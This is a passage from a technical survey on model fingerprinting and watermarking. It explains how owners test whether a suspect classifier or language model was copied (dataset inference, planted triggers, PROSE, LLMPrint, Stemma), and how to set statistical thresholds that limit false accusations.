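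Few pictures would pass by accident, so the method searches for a small change that turns an ordinary picture $x_0$ into a suitable $x'$. Let $F$ be the owner's model, and let $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ be the average class probabilities from the surrogates and the independent models. For each class, the method multiplies $\bar S$ by $1-\bar R$ and rescales the results into probabilities $E_t$. It then minimises

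$$-\log\max_t E_t(x')\;-\;H\big(F(x_0),F(x')\big)\;+\;H\big(F(x'),\bar S(x')\big),$$

where the cross-entropy $H$ is large when two predictions disagree. The first term favours a label that the surrogates give and the independent models avoid. The second pushes the owner's model away from its original answer, and the third keeps the surrogates in agreement with the owner's model.

All ten new surrogates matched the fingerprint more often than any of the ten new independent models did. But the independent models matched far more often than intended. With the smallest changes that Lukas and colleagues allowed, surrogates matched on 85% of the examples and independent models on 42%. With the largest changes, the rates were 98% and 75%. Some of the examples' near-perfect success on the 36 models used to find them therefore did not carry over to other models.

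One reason is that the examples often cause confusion between similar classes. An independent classifier that misclassifies an altered picture of a cat will probably label it "dog", as the owner's model does. Training data also matter, since independent models trained on CINIC, which adds other photographs of the same ten classes, matched significantly less often than those trained on the owner's pictures.

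A verdict from this method assumes that the owner's 18 independent models are typical of all innocent ones. This assumption would fail if a competitor trained on the same public pictures and its network shared more of the owner's weaknesses than those 18 did. The method can tolerate less resemblance of this kind than IPGuard can, because well-trained surrogates and independent models differed by only about 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues point out that an accuser could also cheat by leaving the independent models out of the search.

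Other fingerprints also have trouble when independently trained models resemble the owner's. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested SAC, which measures a distance between two models' outputs. On a dataset of dog breeds, the average distance from the owner's model was 0.080 for independent models and 0.079 for models reused from it.

Conferrable examples can miss copies too. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, reduced the surrogates' match rate to 15%, though they were as accurate as the owner's model.

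### Training data as evidence

The methods described so far test whether two models have similar decision boundaries, whereas *dataset inference* tests whether the suspect model's boundary shows traces of the owner's training data. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) starts from the observation that every copy retains some of what the owner's model learned from that data, whether the thief took the weights or only trained the copy on the model's answers.

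On the fruit map, training tends to push the line away from the fruit in the training set, so that each gets its label with some margin. Other fruit don't affect where the line goes. If the owner's training fruit are on average 1.4 units from the suspect model's line and comparable fresh fruit are only 1.1 units away, the suspect model probably learned from the owner's data. The distance for a single fruit is weak evidence, because a more typical apple tends to be farther from the line even if the model never trained on it.

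Maini and colleagues derive the effect exactly for a simple linear classifier. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$, a signal that reveals the label, and $D$ coordinates of pure noise $z$ with variance $\sigma^2$. After one pass through the training data, the weights on the noise coordinates are $w=\sum_i y_i z_i$. The noise therefore contributes the following to the margin of training example $j$:

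$$y_j\,w\cdot z_j=\lVert z_j\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}y_i y_j\,z_i\cdot z_j .$$

The sum averages zero, but the first term averages $D\sigma^2$, because the example's own noise is part of the weights. A fresh example has no such term, so the margin is on average $D\sigma^2$ larger for training examples. With 900 noise coordinates and 50,000 training examples, guessing from a single example whether it was in the training set would be correct only about 53% of the time, but averaging over the whole set makes an error practically impossible.

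Real networks have no such formula, so the owner has to estimate the margins by experiment:

1. **Measure distances.** The owner adds random noise to a picture and keeps stepping in the same direction until the label changes. Ten directions from each of three kinds of noise give 30 distances per picture. This procedure, called Blind Walk, needs only labels.
2. **Learn what training pictures look like.** The owner computes these 30 numbers on its own model, for both its private training pictures and public pictures that the model did not learn from. It then trains a small two-layer network, the *regressor*, to give low scores to the private pictures and high scores to the public ones.
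3. **Question the suspect model.** The owner repeats the distance measurements on the suspect model, with $m$ private and $m$ public pictures, and feeds the results to the regressor.
4. **Compare the averages.** A one-sided t-test checks whether the private pictures score lower than the public ones.

If $\bar c$ is an average score and $s^2$ the variance of the scores, the test uses

$$\Delta\mu=\bar c_{\text{public}}-\bar c_{\text{private}},\qquad t=\frac{\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{(s^2_{\text{public}}+s^2_{\text{private}})/m}} .$$

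The resulting *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect model really treats both sets alike. The owner declares the model stolen if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.01. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the test cannot show that a model wasn't stolen.

The table shows results with ten private pictures.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10: $\Delta\mu$ | p-value | CIFAR-100: $\Delta\mu$ | p-value |
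|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 1.82 | $10^{-42}$ | 1.97 | $10^{-44}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.84 | $10^{-27}$ | 1.42 | $10^{-10}$ |
| Different architecture, trained on the owner's data | 1.40 | $10^{-10}$ | 1.47 | $10^{-14}$ |
| Surrogate from class probabilities | 1.05 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.18 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Surrogate from labels | 1.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

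Ten pictures were too few to identify the CIFAR-100 surrogates, but fewer than 50 were enough to reach the 1% significance level in most cases. Measuring 100 pictures takes up to 30,000 queries.

The most troubling result is that the test flagged the network with a different architecture more confidently than either surrogate, although that network was trained on the owner's data without any use of the owner's model. Training on that data counts as theft only if the data were private. If two companies licensed the same photo collection, or gathered the same pictures from the web, the test would flag one company's model as a copy of the other's, even though the company had never queried that other model. The judge must therefore establish that nobody else could have got the data legitimately before concluding that a *model* was copied.

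### Innocent models that dataset inference flags

Training on private data may not protect an innocent host from an accusation of piracy. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed a flaw in the original control experiment. The independent CIFAR-10 model was trained on the same public pictures that the test used for comparison, so its decision boundary should have been farther from those pictures, which makes an accusation less likely.

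They set up a fairer control by splitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random. The owner's model learned from one half and the innocent model from the other. The separate test pictures, which neither model had trained on, served for comparison. With ten private pictures, the test still classified the innocent model as stolen, with a $\Delta\mu$ of 1.14 and a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. The owner's model had a $\Delta\mu$ of 1.62. On CIFAR-100 the innocent model's p-value was about 0.01, which is low enough for an accusation at the usual 5% level.

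Szyller and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations. They first return to the linear classifier and suppose that the owner reveals only $k$ of its $m$ training examples. If the judge sets the threshold halfway between the margins expected for a guilty and an innocent model, the false positive rate is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D=10$ and $m=50{,}000$, the rate is still 31% when the owner reveals 10,000 examples. With $D=900$, as in Maini and colleagues' calculation, and only ten examples, the formula gives 44%. A very large $D$ would reduce the rate, but under Szyller and colleagues' assumptions about the strength of the signal, $D=1{,}000$ already limits the classifier's accuracy on new data to 62%.

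Small-sample error can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. The errors that the formula describes shrink as $k$ grows, but the accusation against the innocent network became stronger as the owner revealed more pictures, up to 100. This suggests a systematic difference between the two sets of pictures.

Their other explanation is a proof that two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of data, will have similar margins on any given input with probability at least one half. This makes it plausible that an innocent model would resemble the owner's, but it does not explain why a network would place its boundary farther from one set of unfamiliar pictures than from another. If the two sets were interchangeable, the average distances should be about equal. Perhaps the benchmark's training and test pictures differ slightly, or the experiment processed them differently, and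 the regressor learned to detect the difference. The risk of this would be greater in a real dispute, because a company's private data and the public pictures it uses for comparison usually come from different places.

Whatever the cause of the error, two attempts to fix it failed. The p-value was still about $10^{-11}$ when the regressor was given some of the innocent model's training pictures as extra comparison data, and about $10^{-7}$ with a larger regressor. *Holmes* (2025) found the same kind of error in image classifiers fine-tuned separately from two public networks, VGG16 and ResNet18. Dataset inference classified the models as stolen in every comparison.

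Szyller and colleagues imagine a vendor that generates synthetic financial data for each client from the same distribution. Two clients would share no records, but the test might still wrongly identify one client's model as stolen from the other. *LiteGuard* (2026), which proposes a different fingerprint, recommends treating any fingerprint match as preliminary evidence because false matches can lead to wrongful legal claims.

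### Keeping the comparison data secret

Dataset inference also needs comparison pictures that the suspect model has not learned from. A host that knows them can train on them too, which would reduce the difference the test measures. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that the method works only while the comparison set stays private. Their own test for language models avoids the problem by using the order of the training examples.

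The owner could set aside part of its private data before training. This would also make the comparison fairer, since the reserved data and the training data would have the same origin. But the owner's model could not learn from the reserved part, and an owner that had already trained on everything would have nothing left to set aside. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) is an attempt to do without a reserved set.

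To run the test, the owner also has to disclose the pictures to the host. With medical or insurance records, this could break the law. Szyller and colleagues suggest oblivious inference, a cryptographic method that lets a model answer a query without revealing the query to its host. But the host would have to install software for this, and a guilty host has little reason to do so.

A thief can defeat the test even without knowing the comparison pictures. Szyller and colleagues gave a thief the owner's entire dataset and the same architecture, which should make detection as easy as possible, and had the thief use adversarial training. On the fruit map, this moves the line so that small disturbances in general are less likely to cross it, which makes distances measured with random noise weaker evidence of which fruit were in the training set. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on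 CIFAR-100, so the test was inconclusive. Walking up to four times as far from each picture did not help. Adversarial training also reduced the stolen model's accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Someone who stole only the weights might not have enough data to do the same.

*Membership is Ownership* (2026) adapts the idea to diffusion models, which generate images, and adds a second condition. The first condition is that the suspect model must show more memorisation of the owner's private pictures than a calibrated false positive rate allows. The second is that the owner's model must reconstruct those pictures significantly better than every public reference model, which excludes pictures that any good image generator could reproduce. The second condition would not protect an innocent developer who had trained on the same private pictures, because that developer's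 model would have memorised them too.

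## How is a language model questioned when only its text can be read?

A classifier's answers are easy to compare because they come from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole paragraph that mentions Paris. An owner therefore needs a rule for which replies count as a match, and the choice of rule can change the verdict.

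Replies to the same prompt also vary, by an amount the host controls through a setting called the *temperature*. A tester therefore has to send the prompt many times and count the replies to learn which of two words the model is more likely to produce.

A host's hidden instructions, the *system prompt*, can also change the replies, and some software adds them by default. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models. If the host supplies no instructions, the models' software inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." It also wraps the question in a *chat template*, fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the owner prepared the trigger set by feeding bare questions to its own model, it would then be comparing answers to different inputs.

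Whether the owner's model used a chat template made a large difference when Zhang and colleagues tested four existing methods. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen independent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54 when the owner's model took bare text and most suspect models used chat templates, and between 0.62 and 0.85 when the owner's model used a template too.

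### When does a reply match?

Suppose an owner has trained its model to answer "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany, an example from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025). The suspect model replies, "The official language is German (Deutsch)." Four common-sense rules lead to different verdicts on this reply.

| Rule | A reply matches if | Verdict |
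|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it consists of "Deutsch" and nothing else | no match |
| Exact prefix | it begins with "Deutsch" | no match |
| Substring | "Deutsch" occurs anywhere in it | match |
| Keyword | it contains a word from an agreed list, here "Deutsch" or "German" | match |

The prefix rule accepts a reply that starts with the planted answer and then continues. But both strict rules miss a copy whose host has told it to answer in full sentences. The looser rules would catch that copy but would also produce more false positives. An independent model could easily have written the reply above, and almost any competent model would satisfy the keyword rule. The substring rule would even accept a reply that mentions only "Deutschland". A judge therefore has to apply the same rule to independent models before deciding what match rate is suspicious.

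In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted 1,024 of Nasery and colleagues' question-and-answer pairs in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then gave the exact expected reply 99.8% of the time. After they added a system prompt telling the model to advertise the chatbot's name before answering, the match rate fell to 10%, although the weights had not changed. Exact matching rejects a reply that gives the planted answer after an advertisement, just as it rejects a reply without the planted answer.

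### Planted questions and answers

Training a language model to give secret answers follows directly from Adi and colleagues' method, which used abstract images. The result is a watermark, although the papers call it a fingerprint.

*Instructional Fingerprinting* (2024) trains a model to give one fixed, unusual reply to a few meaningless strings. In the version that Sun and colleagues rebuilt from the published code, eight secret strings produce the same Japanese text. The training set also contains eight similar strings that should not produce it, so that the model gives this reply only to the secret strings. It includes 112 ordinary instructions as well, to preserve the model's general abilities.

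The owner needs only one exact match in eight attempts, since an independent model is very unlikely to produce the secret reply by accident. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of a marked model, each on a different dataset. One copy gave the reply twice in eight attempts, two gave it once and the fourth never did, so the test identified three of the four. None of the three unmarked models gave the reply.

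No customer types random strings of characters into a chatbot, so a host can refuse them without annoying anyone. Nasery and colleagues therefore use ordinary questions. They use a great many because they assume that the owner can use each question only once, since the host may record it and block it afterwards. An owner that supplies several companies may also want a separate set of questions for each, to find out which of them leaked the model.

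Natural questions are harder to plant than random strings. If the owner trains a model to answer a sensible question with a random word, it has to push against everything the model has learned about such questions, and the model gets worse at other tasks. Nasery and colleagues' remedy, *Perinucleus sampling*, is to choose answers that are unusual but sensible. Let $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots$ be the probabilities that the original model gives to possible first tokens of the answer. The owner finds the smallest $n$ for which

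$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n\ge t$$

and picks one of the next $k$ tokens at random.

Suppose the model gives "German" a probability of 0.70, "The" 0.12, "Deutsch" 0.03, "Germany" 0.02 and "Official" 0.01. With $t=0.8$ and $k=3$, the settings in the main experiments, the first two tokens add up to 0.82, which exceeds $t$, so the owner picks one of the next three, perhaps "Deutsch". In the experiments, the original model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 0.014.

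To further limit the damage, the owner averages the new weights with the original ones after every training step, with the original ones counting for three quarters of the average. The owner also uses text generated by the original model for a quarter of the training data.

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 prompt-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could add, with little loss of performance on a standard set of benchmarks. After further training on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, more of these pairs survived than pairs with random answers. The researchers counted a pair as surviving if the planted token was still the most probable one. A tester who sees only randomly sampled text cannot observe this directly.

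Sun and colleagues got a much worse result with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in which none of 1,024 pairs survived fine-tuning on any of four datasets, including Alpaca. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used a smaller model, planted the pairs by training a small add-on to its weights, and required an exact reply. Even so, pairs that survive fine-tuning in one model may not survive it in another.

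The random choice among $k$ answers also limits false positives. As long as the owner keeps the choice secret, an independent model will match at most one pair in $k$ on average. For $k=3$ that is a third of all pairs, far more than real independent models seem to match. Sun and colleagues' unmarked models matched none of the 1,024 pairs. But because their threshold allowed for the worst case, the test classified a lightly pruned copy as independent even though it matched 35% of the pairs.

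### A planted habit instead of planted answers

Extraction removes planted question-answer pairs, just as it removes abstract-image marks from classifiers, because the thief never asks the secret questions. Sun and colleagues' method, PROSE, avoids this by placing the mark in answers to ordinary questions. It trains a model to structure the last sentence of an answer in particular ways whenever the question belongs to a chosen subject, such as school mathematics.

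One of the four patterns for mathematics links a calculation, the act of reaching a result, and a number. Both "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" fit this pattern. To compare sentences with different wording, the method turns each one into an *abstract meaning representation*, a diagram of its concepts and the relations between them. It then replaces specific words and numbers with categories such as "verb" and "number".

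The owner asks another language model to answer mathematics questions using these patterns and discards any answer whose last sentence does not fit closely enough. The owner then trains its own model on 500 of the remaining answers, along with 500 ordinary answers to keep the habit from spreading to other subjects. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions, and an automatic grader decides whether the last sentence of each answer fits one of the patterns. If at least 22 do, the suspect counts as derived from the owner's model.

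Sun and colleagues used PROSE to mark three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested each under 19 conditions, including different temperatures, system prompts, compression and pruning. PROSE identified the model in all 57 cases. It worked even when another model translated the replies into French and back, a step that reduced the match rates of Instructional Fingerprinting and the method of Nasery and colleagues to zero. Four fine-tuned copies also retained the marked behavior.

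To test extraction, Sun and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 of the marked model's replies. When only 50 of these were answers to mathematics questions, 57 of the student's 100 test answers fitted the patterns. With no mathematics questions, the test did not identify the student, but a thief who wants the model's mathematical ability has to collect the answers that carry the mark. The five rival methods failed at every proportion of mathematics questions.

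There is much less evidence about false positives. Sun and colleagues tested only three unmarked models, and they used the same three to set the threshold. None produced a match on 100 mathematics questions, so they calculated that an innocent model should match on at most 2.95% of questions. In a version of the method for medical questions, the same three models matched on 6%, 7% and 10%. Using 10% in their formula raises the threshold from 22 to 29. This would not have changed any verdict on the unmodified marked models, which all scored at least 94, but it shows that a threshold calculated for one subject may not hold for another.

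If training on 50 answers is enough to transfer the behavior, an innocent developer's model might also acquire it from web training data that include some of the marked model's replies. Tests on three untouched original models can't show how often that would happen.

### Prompts built on a finished model

TRAP and ProFLingo, both from 2024, work on models that have no planted mark. They search for text that makes the model give an answer chosen in advance. According to *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), TRAP aims for a random string, while ProFLingo checks whether the suspect model reproduces a target response.

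TRAP uses a search method called *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), which researchers also use to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The search starts with filler text next to the question. It calculates which token replacements should make the desired answer more probable, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text is usually gibberish.

TRAP is meant to recognise one exact model, so its prompts may fail on a fine-tuned copy. Models unrelated to the owner's also sometimes give the expected strings. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one independent model gave 56% of the strings expected from Llama-3-8B, though none gave any of those expected from two Qwen models.

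*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which records only which of two words the model is more likely to produce first, rather than a complete answer. Like IPGuard, it tests close to the decision boundary, here treating every possible first token as a class.

The owner picks two words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". GCG then adjusts 20 further tokens to minimise

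$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)+\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|+\beta\max\Big(0,\;\log\!\!\sum_{k\neq +,-}\!\! e^{z_k}-z^+\Big).$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the model's raw scores for the two words, the $z_k$ are its scores for all other tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. The first term favours one of the words, and the second keeps its lead small. Hu and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$, which makes these two terms together smallest when the scores are equal, so the search aims for the boundary itself. The third term makes the chosen word more likely than all tokens outside the pair combined. Without it, a slight change to the model might make it output an unrelated word. Hu and colleagues also tried IPGuard's original objective, which lacks this safeguard, and it identified no copies.

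If the suspect model returns only text, the tester sends each of 300 prompts 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries, and counts how often each word comes first in the responses. The match rate is the share of pairs for which the suspect model and the owner's model favour the same word.

The published rule treats a tie as a preference for the first word, even when both counts are zero. A chatbot that begins every reply with "Sure" would therefore appear to favour the first word of every pair, and would match the owner's model wherever that model also favoured the first word. In one experiment, the false positive rate rose to 9.3% when Hu and colleagues submitted each prompt 200 times, although more queries should make the counts more reliable. They attribute the increase to chance agreement.

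LLMPrint's designers tested it on several hundred popular fine-tuned and compressed models from a public repository, each derived from one of five originals. A model derived from one original served as an independent model for the other four. At 100 repetitions, LLMPrint identified 81% to 98% of derived models, depending on the original and the type of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of independent ones. In the same tests on Llama-3-8B, TRAP found 60% of the fine-tuned copies but also flagged half of the independent models.

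Hu and colleagues argue that most of the copies LLMPrint missed had become much worse models. This is true of the missed copies of Mistral-7B, which had lost an average of 22 percentage points on whichever of three benchmarks had fallen most. For the other four originals, the average loss was only 6 to 9 points, which a host might well accept in a model adapted to a special purpose.

### Asking for a letter

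Wu and colleagues' method, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* (TCF), gives the suspect model multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D. A simple program reads the letter from each reply and counts an unclear reply as a miss. This format gives the language model a fixed set of labels, like the one that makes classifiers easy to compare.

The owner takes a multiple-choice question and picks an answer that its model considers unlikely. It then uses GCG to find extra text that makes the model choose this answer. For a question about which type of mineral varies in colour, the added text included the words "Sampler Member Name". If $q(t\mid p)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $t$ to prompt $p$, and $p^0$ and $p^u$ are the prompts without and with the added text, TCF measures the change by

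$$\Gamma=\min\big\{L(p^u,t),\,-L(p^0,t)\big\},\qquad L(p,t)=\log\frac{q(t\mid p)}{1-q(t\mid p)}.$$

A value of 2 means that the answer had a probability of at most 0.12 before the change and at least 0.88 after it. The search stops once $\Gamma$ reaches the required level. Wu and colleagues found that stronger changes could also make independent models more likely to give the same answer. This problem, called transferability, also affects adversarial images.

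*Stemma* needs no gibberish. Zhang and colleagues look through 3,000 existing multiple-choice questions for mistakes that the owner's model already makes. They ask each question four times with the options in a different order and keep it only if it passes three checks:

1. The owner's model chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders, so the choice doesn't merely reflect a liking for the letter B.
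2. On average, it gives this answer at least as high a probability as the best alternative.
3. An unrelated model chooses the answer less than half the time.

The trigger set consists of the 40 questions that rank highest on a combination of how confidently the original model gives a wrong answer and how rarely the unrelated model gives the same one. On 40 random questions, a chat model derived from Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the original 32 times, and an unrelated model agreed 21 times. Using 40 selected questions widened the gap considerably, with the derived model agreeing 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times.

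The next table compares the designers' own tests. The numbers of derived and independent models are for each owner's model.

| | LLMPrint | TCF | Stemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's models | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Derived models | 114–167 | 9–16 | 7 |
| Independent models | 526–579 | 8–11 | 48 |
| Queries per suspect model | 30,000 | 20 | 160 |
| Derived models identified | 81–98% | no single threshold; AUC 0.94–1.00 | 87.8% |
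| False positives | 0–1.5% | no single threshold | 1%, fixed afterwards |

A multiple-choice test is easy to score, but it makes accidental matches far more common. No independent model will produce a secret Japanese text by luck, but a model guessing among four letters will match a quarter of the time. TCF's results for Llama-3-8B show how narrow the gap between derived and independent models can be. The owner's own model gave only 13 of the 20 expected answers. The highest-scoring independent models gave 7, while 11 of the 13 derived models gave at least 8 and the other two gave 6 and 7. A threshold of 8 would have worked quite well here, but some derived models scored only one answer higher than the best independent ones.

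This problem can exist even when the AUC is near 1, because AUC measures only how often derived models rank above independent ones. A judge with one suspect model must choose a threshold without seeing the ranking. Stemma's figures have a milder form of the same weakness. Its 1% false positive rate is based on a threshold derived from the test models themselves, so a threshold fixed in advance might perform differently on new models.

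There is good evidence that Stemma tolerates different hosts. Zhang and colleagues ran seven chat models with 11 other configurations each, including role-play instructions, added documents and different sampling settings. The method identified 93.5% of the derived models at a 1% false positive rate. In a smaller test of TCF, Wu and colleagues queried a Llama-3 chat model through a commercial service. The model gave 29% of its expected answers, compared with 0% to 12% for three independent models.

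In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, LLMPrint identified only 7% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate, far below its designers' figures. Chat templates probably explain much of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model text without a chat template, a rival method that compares next-word agreement with that of control models reached an AUC of 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. At a 1% false positive rate, however, Stemma identified 90% of derived models and the rival method 82%.

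Both multiple-choice methods rely on behaviour that a surrogate might learn, but only Wu and colleagues tested a case of pure extraction. They trained a Llama-2 model on Mistral-7B's answers to 2,472 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Training raised its AUC against independent models from 0.31 to 0.88, which suggests that the surrogate had learned some of Mistral's weaknesses along with its answers, though they tested only one surrogate. Zhang and colleagues classed models as related if one inherited the other's weights, so their benchmark results do not show whether Stemma could identify a surrogate trained from scratch.

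### Comparing general answering style

*LLMmap* (2025) compares a suspect model with known models without needing expected answers. It sends the suspect a set of handwritten questions and uses a trained network to turn the replies into a list of numbers that captures features such as vocabulary and style. It then looks for the closest entry in a database of known models. Because the score is a distance, the verifier doesn't have to decide whether a reply such as "German (Deutsch)" matches an expected answer of "Deutsch".

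This is a sensible way to identify which of several known models a service is running, but ancestry is harder to establish because fine-tuning often aims to change how a model writes. Hu and colleagues tested whether LLMmap, given a database of their five original models, could pick out models derived from Llama-3-8B. Among fine-tuned models, it identified 79% of the derived ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. Among compressed models, it identified 33% and wrongly flagged 56%, so an independent model was more likely to match than a derived one. Hu and colleagues designed a competing method, but Zhang and colleagues also found LLMmap unreliable. Its AUC was 0.85 when the owner's model was a chat model and 0.48 when it was a model that took bare text.

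Such a database search also returns the closest entry when the suspect model's true ancestor is missing, so it will always match an innocent model from an unknown developer to one of the entries. The owner therefore needs to set a maximum distance beyond which the search reports no match. Style also spreads through published text and, as Tian found, through earlier turns of a conversation.

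## How many matching answers are enough for a verdict?

To set a threshold, the judge has to know how likely an innocent model is to reach it. The judge can calculate this for some tests but has to measure it on real models for the rest.

### Accidental matches

Suppose an independent model matches each trigger with probability $p$, and a match on one trigger makes a match on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it matches one particular group of $j$ triggers and misses the other $n-j$ is $p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$. There are $\binom{n}{j}$ such groups, so the number of matches $M$ follows a *binomial distribution*, and the chance of at least $m$ matches is

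$$\Pr(M\ge m)=\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The judge chooses an acceptable false positive rate and sets the threshold at the smallest $m$ that keeps this sum below that rate. Poursiami and colleagues did this for 50 triggers with randomly drawn labels, for which $p$ is one divided by the number of classes.

| Classes | Average accidental matches | Matches needed for a rate below 1% | Matches needed for a rate below 0.1% |
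|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.3 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 11 | 14 |
| 26 | 1.9 | 7 | 8 |

These thresholds are surprisingly low. With ten classes, a copy that has forgotten 36 of its 50 triggers still fails the stricter test.

Szyller and colleagues give a more extreme example in their paper on DAWN, the scheme that alters a few of a service's answers. A classifier has 256 classes, the trigger set has 70 inputs, and the judge tolerates errors on 80% of them, so 14 matches are enough. An independent model would get 0.27 matches on average. Its chance of getting 14 or more is about $3\times10^{-20}$, below $2^{-64}$.

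That figure is for one trigger set. DAWN keeps a separate set for each customer, and a judge who doesn't know which customer leaked the answers has to try them all. With a million customers, the chance that at least one set matches by accident is up to a million times higher. To compensate, Szyller and colleagues required a chance below $10^{-6}\times2^{-64}$ for each set, this time tolerating errors on half the triggers. A ten-class model then needs 109 triggers, compared with about 80 for a single customer. The increase is small because the chance of an accidental verdict falls exponentially as the trigger set grows.

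### How much depends on the chance of one match

With 100 triggers and a threshold of 30 matches, an independent model with $p=0.10$ has a $2.4\times10^{-8}$ probability of reaching the threshold, or about one in 41 million. If $p=0.28$, the probability is 36%.

Both values of $p$ are realistic. Liu and colleagues tried several schemes on independent CIFAR-10 models and recorded the highest match rate for each. The highest rate was 10% for abstract images with random labels and 28% for conferrable adversarial examples, the fingerprint that Lukas and colleagues designed to survive extraction. Most of the independent models must have scored below 28%, but a judge has to rule on one particular model, which may be the one with the highest rate. To make a false positive as unlikely at 28% as it was at 10%, the judge would have to demand 55 matches instead of 30. Lukas and colleagues themselves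 measured an average match rate of 42%, at which an innocent model would reach 30 matches more than 99% of the time.

The result is so sensitive to $p$ because each additional match the judge requires adds another factor of $p$. Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, exploit this by reducing $p$. They add a logo or a pattern of coloured pixels to ordinary pictures, and search for a position where the addition doesn't disturb unmarked networks. In their example, the owner needs at least 15 matches on 20 triggers. Halving $p$ then makes an accidental verdict over 25,000 times less likely, since the 15 required matches alone contribute a factor of $2^{15}$, or 32,768. An owner who believes that $p$ is half its true value will understate the false positive rate by the same amount.

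The value of $p$ depends on how the owner chose the expected labels. If an independent model puts a share $q_c$ of the triggers in class $c$, and the owner assigns the label $c$ to a share $e_c$ of them without regard to the model's answers, then on average

$$p=\sum_{c} q_c\,e_c .$$

Labels drawn evenly from $C$ classes make every $e_c$ equal to $1/C$ on average, which gives the $p=1/C$ used above. But if a network classifies 60% of strange images as "frog" and the owner has labelled every trigger "frog", then $p$ is 0.60. *ChainMarks* (2025) accounts for such uneven answers by basing its threshold on the number of matches that a guessing attack achieves on an actual network.

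Assuming that an independent model is equally likely to choose any class can also overestimate how often it will match by chance. Szyller and colleagues made this assumption for DAWN "for simplicity", but DAWN's triggers are ordinary pictures with wrong labels, and a good independent classifier usually gives the right label. Liu and colleagues found match rates of at most 1% for DAWN on independent CIFAR-10 models.

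Language models have no short list of classes, so the owner needs another way to limit $p$. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) plants answers to ten secret questions, picks each answer from a list of 256, and accepts two matches as proof. It reports a false positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000, which corresponds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental match per question. The paper argues that this chance may be well below 1/256, because a model can reply with any word in its vocabulary. But 1/256 is the safer assumption for an accusation, and it raises the false positive rate to about one in 1,500.

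Wu and colleagues use 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model that guessed at random would give at least 8 of the expected answers about 10% of the time. With 100 questions and the same 40% threshold, the chance falls to about one in 1,500. Adding questions therefore makes a guessing model much less likely to reach the threshold, provided that each question is independent evidence.

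### Matches that come together

Guo and Potkonjak state that their calculation treats the triggers as independent. This holds when the owner draws each label separately at random, because a match on one image then does not change the chance of a match on the next.

Matches on different triggers aren't independent in EWE, the mark that makes a classifier label stamped pictures of a 1 as "9", because every trigger has the same expected label. If each innocent network put all the stamped pictures in a single class, and that class were "9" for one network in ten, the average match rate would still be 10%. But one innocent network in ten would match all 100 triggers, so the false positive rate would be 10% instead of one in 41 million.

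Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, tested 100 trigger sets of each kind on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and estimated the match rate that an unmarked network would exceed only 5% of the time. It was 15.0% for abstract images with random labels, almost exactly what the binomial calculation gives. It was as high as 48.7% for noise-overlaid pictures that were all labelled with one randomly chosen class. The average match rate should still be near 10% when the class is random, so the higher figure probably reflects networks that put most of the noisy pictures in the same class.

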